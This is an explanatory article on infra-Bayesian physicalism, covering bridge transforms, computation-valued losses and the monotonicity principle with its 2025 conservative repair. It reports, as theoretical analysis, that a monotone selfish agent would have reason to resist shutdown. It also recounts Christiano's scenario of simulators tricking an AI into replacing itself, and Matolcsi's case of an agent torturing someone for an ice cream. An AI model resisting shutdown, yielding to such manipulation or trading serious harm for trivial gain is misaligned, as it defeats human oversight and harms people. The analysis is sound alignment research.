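Kosoy and Appel reply that this bound applies to prediction, and that an agent learning to earn rewards may lose far more when the truth is complex. For example, an agent that earns a reward only by entering the right 20-bit password will need about half a million attempts on average. A single wrong prediction can also be disastrous if the agent acts on it.

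Paul Christiano first articulated a more speculative worry, that somebody could exploit the length of the bridge rules. Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws might want to influence ours. They could simulate everything our AI system sees and store the results somewhere that is very easy to describe. If this makes the bridge rules 100 bits shorter, the hypothesis that the system is inside their simulation gets about $10^{30}$ times as much weight as the truth. The simulators can then make one false prediction at a well-chosen moment, for instance that something wonderful will happen if the system replaces itself with a program of their design. The system discovers the mistake only after it has replaced itself. Kosoy told Filan that the scenario sounds absurd but becomes more convincing the more she thinks about it. The simulators would have to work out in some detail what the system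 will see. Physicalism takes away their 100-bit advantage but doesn't rule them out.

### Physics and computations in one hypothesis

A physicalist hypothesis has a mathematical part and a physical part. The mathematical part uses a finite set $R$ of programs and a finite set $\Sigma$ of possible outputs. A computational universe $y$ assigns an output to every program, and $\Gamma = \Sigma^R$ is the set of all such assignments. If three programs each output 0 or 1, there are eight computational universes, and only one is right about all three programs. An agent without logical omniscience doesn't know which one. $y$ also assigns outputs to programs that never finish, which is harmless because no observation could contradict those outputs.

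The physical part is a finite set $\Phi$ of possible histories of the whole physical universe. Each hypothesis can have its own $\Phi$, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of atoms.

The hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about both parts. It is a closed convex set of "contributions", which are like probability distributions over pairs $(y, x)$ except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1. If a contribution belongs to the set, so does every smaller one, and the probabilities of at least one member add up to 1. Murphy chooses the member with the highest expected loss, and missing probability again adds no loss.

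The connection between the two parts indicates which programs are running. Suppose a computer displays a program's output as a number on a screen. The agent may not know the output, but it knows that the displayed number will match the output, so $\Theta$ assigns zero probability to pairs where they differ.

Kosoy and Appel use a set $\alpha \subseteq \Gamma$ to represent the facts about computations that are "manifest" in physics. The set contains every computational universe that the physical facts leave open, including the true one. A program is running if all members of $\alpha$ agree on its output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later restatement of the theory, illustrates this with the computation 7 × 9. If one member of $\alpha$ gives the answer 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has typed "7 × 9" into a working calculator,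 done the sum in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

The set $\alpha$ can also represent partial information about what programs output. Suppose a light is on exactly when two programs have the same output. If the light is on and nothing else depends on the programs, $\alpha$ contains the universe where both output 0 and the one where both output 1. The physical world then determines that the outputs match, but not what they are.

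### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a belief about pairs $(y, x)$ and returns a belief about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, which include the manifest facts. Write $\mathrm{el}\Gamma$ for the set of pairs $(y, \alpha)$ in which $y$ belongs to $\alpha$. A contribution $\theta$ over triples belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if and only if

$$\operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\Gamma \times \Phi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\,\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s \times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma\times\Phi})_*\,\theta \in \Theta \;\text{ for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

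The first condition requires the true computational universe to be one that physics leaves open. The second is a test that $\theta$ must pass for every function $s$ that swaps computational universes for one another:

1. Replace $y$ with $s(y)$ in every triple, leaving $\alpha$ and $x$ alone.
2. Delete the probability of any triple whose new computational universe is outside its $\alpha$.
3. Drop $\alpha$ from the triples that remain, and check that the result is a contribution that $\Theta$ already contains.

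Informally, if physics leaves several computational universes open, replacing one with another must not conflict with what the hypothesis implies about the physical world. The test is simpler for a single triple $(y, \alpha, x)$, which $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ allows with probability 1 exactly when $y$ is in $\alpha$ and $\Theta$ allows $(y', x)$ with probability 1 for every $y'$ in $\alpha$.

The smallest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp, which is off or on. The program is running if $\alpha$ is $\{0\}$ or $\{1\}$, and not running if $\alpha$ is $\{0,1\}$. In each row of the table, the hypothesis contains every contribution over the pairs listed.

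| Hypothesis | Possible pairs | Can $\alpha$ be $\{0,1\}$? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp copies the output | (0, off), (1, on) | No | The program runs |
| The lamp is off whatever the output | (0, off), (1, off) | Yes | The program may not be running |
| The output is certainly 0 and the lamp may be in either state | (0, off), (0, on) | No | The program runs |

In the first row, suppose the output is 0, the lamp is off and $\alpha$ is $\{0,1\}$. Changing the output to 1 gives the pair (1, off), which the hypothesis excludes, so this triple fails the test. In the second row, the hypothesis allows the pair produced by the same change, so the triple passes. But $\alpha = \{0\}$ also passes, so the transform leaves open whether the program is running. It never establishes that a program is not running, because a more detailed description of the universe might include something that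 depends on the output. The original theory therefore restricts which losses an agent can have.

In the third row, the program counts as running even though the lamp is unrelated to it. Changing the output to 1 fails the test because the hypothesis excludes that output. So for anyone who is certain of the sum, the universe always counts as running "2 + 2".

Physical evidence can also depend only partly on the output. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.3 if the output is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", or 0.4 in total. Kosoy and Appel proved that this overlap is the highest probability the transform allows that the program is not running. In general, the overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

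### Why a single probability is not enough

A Bayesian hypothesis would make the transform almost useless. Suppose the lamp is always off and the agent gives each output a probability of one half. The hypothesis now contains a single full distribution and the contributions below it, so neither (0, off) nor (1, off) can have a probability above one half. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that $\alpha$ is $\{0\}$, $\{1\}$ and $\{0,1\}$. Changing every output to 0 leaves a probability of $a + c$ on (0, off), and changing every output to 1 leaves $b + c$ on (1, off). The test therefore requires

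$$a + c \le \tfrac12, \qquad b + c \le \tfrac12$$

Adding these gives $a + b + 2c \le 1$. If the probabilities add up to 1, $c$ must be zero, so the program is running even though nothing physical depends on it. Murphy could still set $c$ to one half and $a$ and $b$ to zero, but the probabilities would then add up to only one half. With a million equally likely outputs, they would add up to almost zero.

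The agent therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about a program's output before it can meaningfully ask whether the universe is running that program. A logical inductor's prices don't provide this, because each is a single probability. An inductor that prices "the program outputs 1" at 50 cents has the kind of belief under which the program counts as running everywhere. Logical induction and infra-Bayesian physicalism both drop logical omniscience, but the beliefs of one can't be used directly in the other.

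The agent also has to be careful about when it averages its hypotheses. Suppose that on one hypothesis the lamp shows the program's output, and on another it shows the opposite. The program runs on both. If the agent mixes them in equal parts first, the lamp is on half the time whatever the output, and the evidence that the program runs disappears. So the agent applies the transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states, and only then takes the average. With a weight of $\zeta(i)$ on hypothesis $\Theta_i$, its overall belief is

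$$\mathrm{Br}(\zeta \ltimes \Theta) = \sum_i \zeta(i)\, \mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

Kosoy and Appel admit that the intuition about swapping computational universes isn't what led them to the definition, and that most of the definition's support comes from its mathematical properties. For example, applying the transform a second time, with the manifest facts in place of the physical states, adds nothing new. A more detailed physics can reveal more running programs but never hides one already known to run. These properties support the definition, but they don't show that it is the only one possible. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* leaves for future work a proof that some set of axioms picks out exactly one transform.

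### How the agent finds itself

An agent's source code is a program $G$ that takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. A program can obtain its own source code by a standard trick called quining, so the agent can assess whether a hypothetical universe runs $G$, and on which inputs.

Kosoy illustrated the method to Filan with an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares what the universe would look like if $G$ responded to the red room by raising the left hand with what it would look like if $G$ raised the right. If the two universes differ, the physical world depends on what $G$ does when it sees a red room. The universe is then running $G$ on that input, which is what it means for the agent to see the room.

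Infra-Bayesian physicalism needs no bridge rule, which removes most of the appeal of the towel hypothesis. The description of a law of physics that changes when the camera goes black would now have to specify, in physical terms, either the camera or the computation of $G$ on an all-black input. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the shortest such description would add about as many bits as there are in the agent's source code. If the source code is a megabyte, the towel hypothesis needs about 8 million extra bits instead of 20.

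A physicalist agent can also treat its own existence as evidence. If a hypothesis implies that the universe never runs $G$, the agent's choices make no difference there, so it can ignore that hypothesis when it decides what to do. A theory such as evolution therefore gains influence by making the agent's existence likely. A Cartesian agent takes its existence for granted, so it can't favor evolution for explaining it. Hypotheses in which the universe runs $G$ on almost every possible input usually have little influence too, since everything then happens whatever the agent chooses.

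The number of copies of a computation doesn't matter, because $\alpha$ records only whether the computation's output is manifest. Kosoy defends this by arguing that "how many copies?" has no well-defined answer. Two servers running the same AI program in different rooms look like two copies. The count is less clear if the servers stand side by side, if one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or if it just has thicker wires. People who think they should expect to find themselves in universes with more copies of them will disagree, and they can't express their view within the theory.

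AIXI, a Cartesian agent, couldn't learn physicalism for itself, because a physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's source code and AIXI, being uncomputable, has no finite code. But Kosoy told Filan that a Cartesian agent with access to a computer might discover physicalism as one of its hypotheses. That would weaken the case for building physicalist agents, though she thinks analysing what such an agent ends up believing would still require the theory.

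### Choosing a policy

To compare policies, the agent considers what would follow if $G$ behaved according to each one, keeping only the part of its belief that is consistent with that policy. This comparison also requires Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own policy. If a Bayesian agent in the five-and-ten problem were 99 per cent sure of taking the \$5, only 1 per cent of the probability would be left when it considered taking the \$10. Missing probability adds no loss, so almost any action the agent was unlikely to take would look very good. A physicalist agent leaves its own policy completely open, so its hypothesis can pair each choice with a full account of what follows, such as a universe that runs $G$ on the input "I have \$10". The hypothesis can still be wrong about what follows, but the agent's expectation of what it will do no longer distorts the comparison.

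The simplest rule, requiring $G$ to follow the policy on every input, would make the agent responsible for simulations of itself with false memories. Someone could run $G$ on a history in which the agent had performed an experiment that never took place. An agent that had to allow for this could never rely on its memory, so it could never learn.

Kosoy and Appel therefore require $G$ to follow the policy only on "real" histories. Let $G^y(h)$ be the action that $G$ outputs on history $h$ in computational universe $y$. A history is real, given $y$ and $\alpha$, if it meets two conditions:

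- At every earlier point in the history, all members of $\alpha$ agree that $G$ outputs the action recorded there.
- Everything the agent's computer has reported in the history is correct according to $y$.

Let $H_{y,\alpha}$ be the set of real histories. The counterfactual for a policy $\pi$ is then

$$C_\pi = \{(y,\alpha) \in \mathrm{el}\Gamma : G^y(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for every } h \in H_{y,\alpha}\}$$

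and the loss of the policy is the highest expected loss that Murphy can reach within it:

$$L(\pi) = \max_{\substack{\theta \in \mathrm{Br}(\zeta \ltimes \Theta)\\ \operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq C_\pi}} \; \sum_{(y,\alpha)} \theta(y,\alpha)\, L(y,\alpha)$$

The agent chooses the policy with the smallest $L(\pi)$. The histories must form a continuous record, but the hardware can stop between them. Filan asked whether a general anaesthetic would break the chain, and Kosoy answered that it wouldn't, provided the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped. The chain does break in a simulation that skips an earlier input or in which the agent remembers doing something that $G$ would not have done.

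This definition was tentative. It had been proved only that $C_\pi$ does not depend on the policy's behaviour on impossible histories, where the agent remembers departing from that policy. The hope was that later theorems about learning would justify the rest.

They also checked the theory against worlds that do have a clear boundary between agent and environment. If nothing in the environment depends on what the agent would have done in other circumstances, a physicalist agent that cares only about its own experiences assigns each policy the same loss as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent does. The losses can differ when a predictor simulates the agent, as in some versions of Newcomb's problem. For the physicalist agent, a simulation of $G$ seeing an empty box is a real experience of seeing an empty box, so it may count the loss from a situation that never arises outside the predictor's computer.

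Kosoy and Appel use the same quantities to measure how intelligent a program is. They pick policies at random from some baseline mixture and ask how often one does at least as well as the policy $G^*$ that $G$ actually follows:

$$g(G) = -\log \Pr_{\pi}\big[L(\pi) \le L(G^*)\big]$$

With logarithms to base 2, a program scores ten bits if only one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. There is no physicalist version of AIXI with an infinite score. Programs with arbitrarily high finite scores were expected to exist once the theory was extended to an unlimited number of steps, but this hadn't been proved. The score measures intelligence only relative to a chosen baseline, prior and loss function.

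### Losses on computations

The loss $L(y,\alpha)$ depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output, not on physical states. One reason is that every hypothesis has its own set $\Phi$ of physical states. An agent that wants paperclips needs to know what counts as a paperclip whether the true physics concerns atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of. Kosoy and Appel could have added a rule to each hypothesis that translates its physical states into paperclips, but this would be another bridge rule. A short hypothesis could then make the fundamental constants depend on whether every paperclip is red.

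The agent values computations directly. A selfish agent wants the universe to run $G$ on pleasant inputs, such as those of taking a nice bath and eating tasty food, the example Kosoy gave Filan. An agent that cares about other people values the programs that represent them, or one large program that represents a society. To want diamonds, an agent needs some theory of physics that defines "diamond". It then wants the universe to run that theory's computations that contain many diamonds.

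This lets an agent care about things it never observes, which is awkward to arrange when an agent's rewards depend on its observations. It also gives all agents the same kind of loss function. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes this as important for AI alignment, because two Cartesian agents with different sensors have rewards defined over different things, which makes it hard to say what it would mean for them to want the same outcome.

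Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes a strong assumption about value, which is that loss depends only on computations. Under this assumption, a simulated diamond is worth exactly as much as a real one. Filan described one universe that runs on quantum mechanics and contains a computer simulating classical physics, and another that runs on classical mechanics and contains a computer simulating quantum physics. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent essentially can't prefer one to the other. She suggested that some people might find this liberating, because they no longer have to worry about whether they live in a simulation. A critic of the theory answered that drinking a wine is not the same as reading its label, even if both carry the same information. The theorems don't settle this disagreement, because they describe how agents with computational values should act and don't cover somebody who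 wants real diamonds.

It is also unclear whether "this program is running" is an objective fact. In the third row of the lamp table, the program ran because the hypothesis was certain of its output, and certainty seems to belong to the agent, not the universe. Kosoy and Appel answer that an agent that has learned the output is part of the universe, so the output is physically recorded there, and other agents can agree about that. This works for facts that somebody has learned, but less well for a hypothesis that includes from the outset a digit nobody in that universe has calculated, such as the trillionth digit of some number. Kosoy conjectured in 2022 that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, as Bayesians with the same prior do under a theorem of Robert Aumann, but she presented no proof.

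### Finite sets, quantum mechanics and the prior

The original theory assumes finitely many programs, physical states and time steps. Dropping this assumption is nontrivial, because a small change in a hypothesis can then completely change which programs run. Suppose the physical state is a number between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the program outputs 0 and $1/n$ if it outputs 1. However large $n$ is, the two cases are perfectly distinguishable, so the program is running. In the limit, the number is 0 whatever the output, so the program may not be running. In 2023 Kosoy proposed extra mathematical structure on $\Gamma$ that would allow infinitely many programs.

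A set of possible physical histories also suits classical physics better than it suits quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics uses a formula called the Born rule to give probabilities for the results of each measurement, but it gives no joint probabilities for measurements that exclude one another. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses Knightian uncertainty in place of the missing joint probabilities. In its toy model, an agent with a memory tape acts on a quantum environment and measures it. The agent is completely uncertain about its own policy. For each policy, it applies the Born rule to every measurable quantity separately and assumes nothing about how the quantities are correlated. The bridge transform then determines which copies of the agent exist in the universe and which observations are on their tapes.

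According to Kosoy, several copies with different observations can exist at once, but not every possible copy does. Under normal conditions, any statistical test a copy runs will in the long run confirm the usual quantum probabilities. She hadn't been sure the approach would work until a collaborator figured out the details, so the theory could have failed here. That makes the result better evidence for realism than a property designed into the theory, although the model already included the usual probabilities through the Born rule, and the result was that each copy's experience agrees with them. Kosoy notes that somebody still needs to check the result for the revised version of the theory.

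Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism". She thinks it can even be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because a physical theory has no meaning in this framework without beliefs about mathematics.

The prior $\zeta$ remains unsettled. Kosoy and Appel want one that favours simple hypotheses, since the complaint about bridge rules depends on it, but their original work doesn't define one. Kosoy described to Filan how one might adapt Solomonoff's prior, using programs that can consult an outside source of bits about which the agent has Knightian uncertainty. The result would presumably depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, as AIXI does. A prior as broad as Solomonoff's also makes the best policy uncomputable, and even a version with limited resources would need a great deal of computation.

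### Learning mathematics before acting

Kosoy and Appel argued that bridge rules slow learning down, but when they published the theory they had not proved any regret bounds showing that physicalist agents learn faster. Kosoy thought simple bounds were feasible to prove. If an agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in without incurring any loss, its total loss should be about the same as if it had known from the start. The same should hold if it can settle a mathematical question by a calculation without incurring any loss.

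Most important experiments have some downside for the agent, and some would destroy it, such as jumping off a cliff to find out what is at the bottom. For this reason, Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning that drops guarantees about the physical universe. An agent can still learn what programs output by running them, as long as it has enough computing power and the calculations have no side effects that matter.

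Her proposed agent has three parts. A Simulator runs any program it is given. A Learner chooses which programs to run, studies the results, and eventually writes a program for the third part, the Controller, which then interacts with the outside world. The Learner has no contact with that world during training. It has a fixed prior about physics, and it uses the Simulator to work out what this prior implies for different plans.

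Let $\tau$ be the length of the training phase, and let $\mu$ be the Learner's rule for every possible length. Write $\mathcal{L}_\tau(\mu)$ for the loss when the Learner follows $\mu$, and $\mathcal{L}_\tau(\mu;\pi)$ for the loss when it follows $\mu$ for shorter training phases but switches to policy $\pi$ at length $\tau$. In simplified notation, $\mu$ learns a hypothesis $\Theta$ about mathematics if

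$$\sum_{\tau<N} \mathcal{L}_\tau(\mu) \;\le\; \sum_{\tau<N} \Big( \min_{\pi} \mathcal{L}_\tau(\mu;\pi) + p_\tau\, \varepsilon(\Theta, N) \Big)$$

where the error $\varepsilon(\Theta,N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, and $p_\tau$ is the highest probability that the agent's beliefs allow for a universe containing a copy of the agent that has followed $\mu$ so far. On average over training lengths, then, the Learner must do almost as well as the best policy for that amount of computing. The factor $p_\tau$ makes the standard stricter. If the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of existing, it is allowed only 1 per cent of the error, so it can't excuse bad choices by pointing out that it probably wouldn't have been there to make them.

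The Learner has to choose some of its calculations at random. If it sampled in a predictable pattern, Murphy could pick a computational universe where programs behave well in exactly the cases that the Learner checks and badly in all the others. Random sampling prevents this, but if the universe contains enough copies of the agent, even a very unlikely sample will turn up somewhere, and that sample would determine the worst case. Kosoy's definition of $\mathcal{L}_\tau(\mu)$ therefore doesn't penalize a randomized policy if its probabilities are close to those of a policy with a low loss.

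The definition ignores the side effects of the calculations. These effects matter in a theory that assigns losses to computations, because simulating a suffering person to predict what they would do counts as making someone suffer. Kosoy excludes such effects because unlimited experimentation would otherwise be impossible. She also sets no requirements for how the Learner handles programs that never finish.

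An agent that met this standard would come close to the best plan according to its prior about physics, which is weaker than finding out what the physical universe is like. More computing power would not correct a prior that was badly wrong about cliffs. The standard is also only a definition, and no algorithm has yet been shown to satisfy it. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism. It listed finding a notion of regret under which physicalist agents can learn, and proving bounds on that regret, as future work.

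## The monotonicity principle and its repair

The original bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore can't act on a preference for some program not to run. This leads to what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make an outcome worse. Kosoy told Filan that this was the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. A revised transform removed the principle in 2025 but lacks some of the mathematical properties that made the original appealing.

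### Why the original transform implies it

The set $\alpha$ contains the computational universes that physics leaves open, so a smaller $\alpha$ means that more computations are running. If the transform allows a contribution, it also allows any contribution made by moving some of that probability from a set $\alpha$ to a smaller set $\alpha'$ that still contains the true computational universe $y$. For each swap $s$, the transform's test deletes the triples where $s(y)$ lies outside the set, and shrinking the set can only add deletions. The surviving contribution is therefore no larger than before, and since the hypothesis already contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, the new contribution passes the test.

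Repeating the step shrinks $\alpha$ to $\{y\}$, where every program is running. So a hypothesis that allows a program not to run also allows that it runs.

Kosoy and Appel wanted the transform to behave like this because any description of the universe might leave something out. Kosoy gave Filan the example of unknown structures beneath the quantum fields that might encode lots of suffering humans. The same property affects *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, where the highest probability that some copy of the agent has seen a given history is always 1, because a more detailed physics could always contain such a copy. The paper therefore has to work with the highest probability that no copy has seen it.

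Suppose that a program simulates somebody in pain, and that an agent's designers assign a loss of 10 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent leaves its computer off, nothing it knows of depends on the program's output. Murphy can still choose the case where the program is running somewhere, so the worst-case loss is 10. The loss is also 10 if the agent turns the computer on and runs the program, so the agent has no reason to leave the computer off.

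In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this. Replace any loss function $L$ with

$$L_{\max}(y,\alpha) = \max_{\alpha' \subseteq \alpha,\; y \in \alpha'} L(y,\alpha')$$

and the worst-case expected loss stays the same for every belief that the transform produces. The new function never falls when $\alpha$ grows. They therefore require loss functions to have this property from the start.

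### Red rooms and green rooms

Kosoy illustrated the constraint with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The universe may run the agent's program on the red room, the green room, both or neither. The losses must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green}) \ge L(\text{both})$$

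These inequalities don't say which room is better, or by how much. They only make "neither" the worst case and "both" the best.

Suppose the designers want an agent that hates red rooms, and choose losses that break the rule. Taking the maximum as above gives the losses that it would act on:

| What the agent sees | Intended loss | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 3 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
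| Green only | 0 | 7 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |

The agent still prefers seeing only the green room to seeing only the red one. But it won't do anything to avoid the red room if the alternative is seeing nothing, and once it sees the green room, it doesn't mind seeing the red room too.

A loss can also depend on what programs output, so an agent may prefer that a running program output 1 instead of 0. Kosoy doesn't think this changes much.

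### Death and additional worlds

For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel suggest a loss equal to that of its best-off copy. If a copy's history stops early, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. Suppose a full life lasts ten days and each bad day adds 1 to the loss. A copy that dies after six days, one of them bad, has a loss of 5, because the four missing days count as bad. A second copy that lives all ten days, four of them bad, has a loss of 4. The agent's loss is therefore 4, and adding a third copy with ten bad days doesn't change it.

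Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary. An agent could instead add up losses over programs, as long as the total obeyed the inequalities. But under any permitted loss, death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of the agent never makes things worse. Such an agent would have a reason to resist being shut down. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. This agent could never regard the creation of a world unconnected to ours as bad, however miserable its inhabitants were.

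People do imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel nevertheless thought that an AI system with a monotone version of its user's preferences might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but they argued that something must already have gone terribly wrong if those were the only options. It might also create separate worlds, some good and some bad, although it would usually have no incentive to. They made an exception for a system that has to compromise between users, which might make one world for Alice and another for Bob, and overlook that Alice's world contains atrocities against Bob.

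### Matolcsi's argument

David Matolcsi argued in 2023 that the problem extends beyond physicalism. His argument needs one moral assumption, that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person in identical ways grows more slowly than the number of copies. The badness might stop growing after the first copy, or grow with the square root of the number of copies. Kosoy's argument about thick wires and duplicated calculations supports a strong version of this assumption, since on her view the number of copies isn't well defined.

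Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it can't observe, so it assumes that the insides of quarks, for example, already contain an enormous number of copies of this person being tortured in the same way. If there are $10^{20}$ hidden copies and badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, one more adds about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ times as much badness as the first did. The agent makes no such assumption about the ice cream, because hidden ice creams would make the world better. It therefore creates and tortures the person.

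A Bayesian who believes in a vast universe might also expect hidden copies of the torture. But she would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so she could discount both by the same factor and still refuse.

A commenter suggested that an agent this pessimistic would see nothing wrong with any harmful act. Matolcsi replied that the agent soon learns otherwise about things it can observe. If a chair has stayed intact, some law must be stopping Murphy from breaking it, and the agent has a reason not to break it either. The problem remains only for things the agent can't check.

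Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes this because the assumption gives hypotheses natural mathematical properties when the description of physics becomes more detailed. She conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but nobody knows whether they are necessary.

Her reply seems right about ordinary infra-Bayesian agents. Suppose such an agent gives 99 per cent weight to a hypothesis that allows unlimited hidden torture and 1 per cent to a hypothesis that rules it out. Murphy can't change the weights, so torturing somebody still counts for at least 1 per cent of its full badness, which should easily outweigh an ice cream. This argument doesn't apply to a physicalist agent using the original transform, because the transform allows hidden programs under every hypothesis.

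Matolcsi noted that an agent could avoid the problem by counting every copy in full. Infra-Bayesian physicalism would then need substantial changes, since it has no way to count copies.

Another commenter proposed a Murphy that pulls every outcome towards the value of a thoroughly randomized world. On a test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20 per cent, so random interference hurts a good student but helps somebody who is deliberately choosing wrong answers. Similarly, this Murphy would hinder anyone trying to build a hell. This matches common sense about sabotage, but infra-Bayesian guarantees are about the worst case, and the commenter didn't know what the change would do to the proofs.

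### Accepting the principle or avoiding it

Kosoy and Appel listed four responses in 2021, roughly in order of plausibility, and ranked the possibility that the formalism was wrong second. The first was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. On this view, the theory could still describe an advanced AI system, but human preferences would need a separate theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe.

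The third response reinterprets the wish to die as a belief about death. No living agent has experienced death, so an open-minded one gives some probability to an afterlife. Suppose the worst possible life has a loss of 100, and so does death without an afterlife. If the agent thinks that outcome and an afterlife with a loss of 20 are equally likely, death has an expected loss of 60, and the agent will prefer it to a life of torture with a loss of 90. This reproduces the human choice, but it implies that anyone who prefers death to torture must be hoping for an afterlife, and many such people expect no afterlife.

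The last response was to accept the principle and all its odd consequences.

Kosoy later added some stranger possibilities. One is that after enough thought, people would correctly come to believe in a simulator or a deity. Another is that hell is no worse than death, because only a person's best-off future copy matters and a "dead copy" is always available.

She also pointed out that a finite universe can run only a limited number of computations. Running a bad program uses resources that could have gone to a good one, so an agent that values only good programs will usually avoid the bad ones. Matolcsi strongly opposes relying on this. In his example, a child gets an ice cream in return for the torture, and this limit protects the victim only if the agent has something better to do with the same resources.

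A commenter on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* tried to explain the conflicting human preference as a side effect of evolution. Intense suffering usually signalled a serious threat to survival and reproduction, so people evolved a desperate urge to escape it, sometimes even if that meant dying. The commenter admitted that this was speculative. Even if it is true, explaining where a preference came from doesn't show that it is mistaken.

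In a review about a year after the original work, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

### A weaker condition on hypotheses

Kosoy then found a way to change the theory. Let $\Lambda$ be a belief about pairs $(y,\alpha)$, with physical states left out. The original theory in effect accepted $\Lambda$ only if treating $\alpha$ as the physical state and applying the bridge transform again gave back exactly $\Lambda$. That requirement forces $\Lambda$ to include every smaller $\alpha$. Kosoy's weaker version only requires the result to include $\Lambda$, which amounts to two conditions:

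$$\operatorname{supp}\Lambda \subseteq \mathrm{el}\Gamma, \qquad \chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma}\,(s \times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma})_*\,\Lambda \subseteq \Lambda \;\text{ for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The first condition is that physics must not rule out the true computational universe. The second is that if we swap computational universes and delete whatever then violates the first condition, $\Lambda$ must already allow the resulting contributions.

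Suppose there are three computational universes, and $\Lambda$ allows the first to be true while physics leaves all three open. $\Lambda$ must then also allow the second or the third to be true with all three still open. But it doesn't have to allow $\alpha = \{1\}$, so a hypothesis can now imply that a program isn't running.

Marcus Ogren, who developed the idea in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, calls a belief that meets both conditions a computationalist hypothesis. He proves that the conditions still hold after intersecting such hypotheses, averaging them with fixed weights, or combining two of them into the smallest convex set that contains both. Only some of these operations preserve the original condition.

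He also proves that if one program's output determines whether another program runs, the first must be at least partly running. For example, suppose a simulation starts if and only if a guard program outputs 0, and the guard can output only 0 or 1. If physics left both outputs open, the second condition would require the hypothesis to allow either output with the same $\alpha$. But $\alpha$ fixes whether the simulation runs, so one output would contradict it. The guard must therefore be running. If it had more than two possible outputs, it might be only partly running, because physics might reveal only whether the output was 0.

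### The conservative bridge transform

A physical theory is still a belief $\Theta$ about pairs $(y,x)$ of computational universes and physical states, so the agent needs a way to turn it into a computationalist hypothesis. Ogren's conservative bridge transform does this in four steps:

1. Apply the original transform to get $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$.
2. Keep only its maximal members, $\Omega_{\max}$. These are the contributions that the original transform wouldn't allow with any more probability, or with any of their probability moved to a larger $\alpha$.
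3. Apply every swap $s$ to each of these, deleting triples as before.
4. Add all averages, limits and smaller contributions.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{CBr}(\Theta) = \Big[\,\overline{\mathrm{CH}}\,\big\{\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s \times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma\times\Phi})_*\,\omega \;:\; \omega \in \Omega_{\max},\; s:\Gamma\to\Gamma \big\}\Big]^{\downarrow}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{CH}}$ adds the averages and limits and the arrow adds the smaller contributions. "Smaller" here means having less probability on the same triples, so the last step doesn't bring back the smaller sets $\alpha$ that the second step removed. Kosoy's informal reading is that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

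The three lamp hypotheses now give these results:

| Hypothesis | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp copies the output | The program runs | The program runs |
| The lamp is off whatever the output | The program may or may not be running | The program isn't running |
| The output is certainly 0 and the lamp may be in either state | The program runs | The program runs |

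Only the second row changes. The original transform allows $\alpha$ to be $\{0\}$ or $\{0,1\}$ when the output is 0 and the lamp is off. The conservative transform discards $\{0\}$, because all of its probability could move to $\{0,1\}$.

If the program simulates somebody in pain, the loss is now 0 if the computer stays off and 10 if the program runs, so the agent leaves it off. In the example with the two rooms, the agent can act on the intended losses. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off copy.

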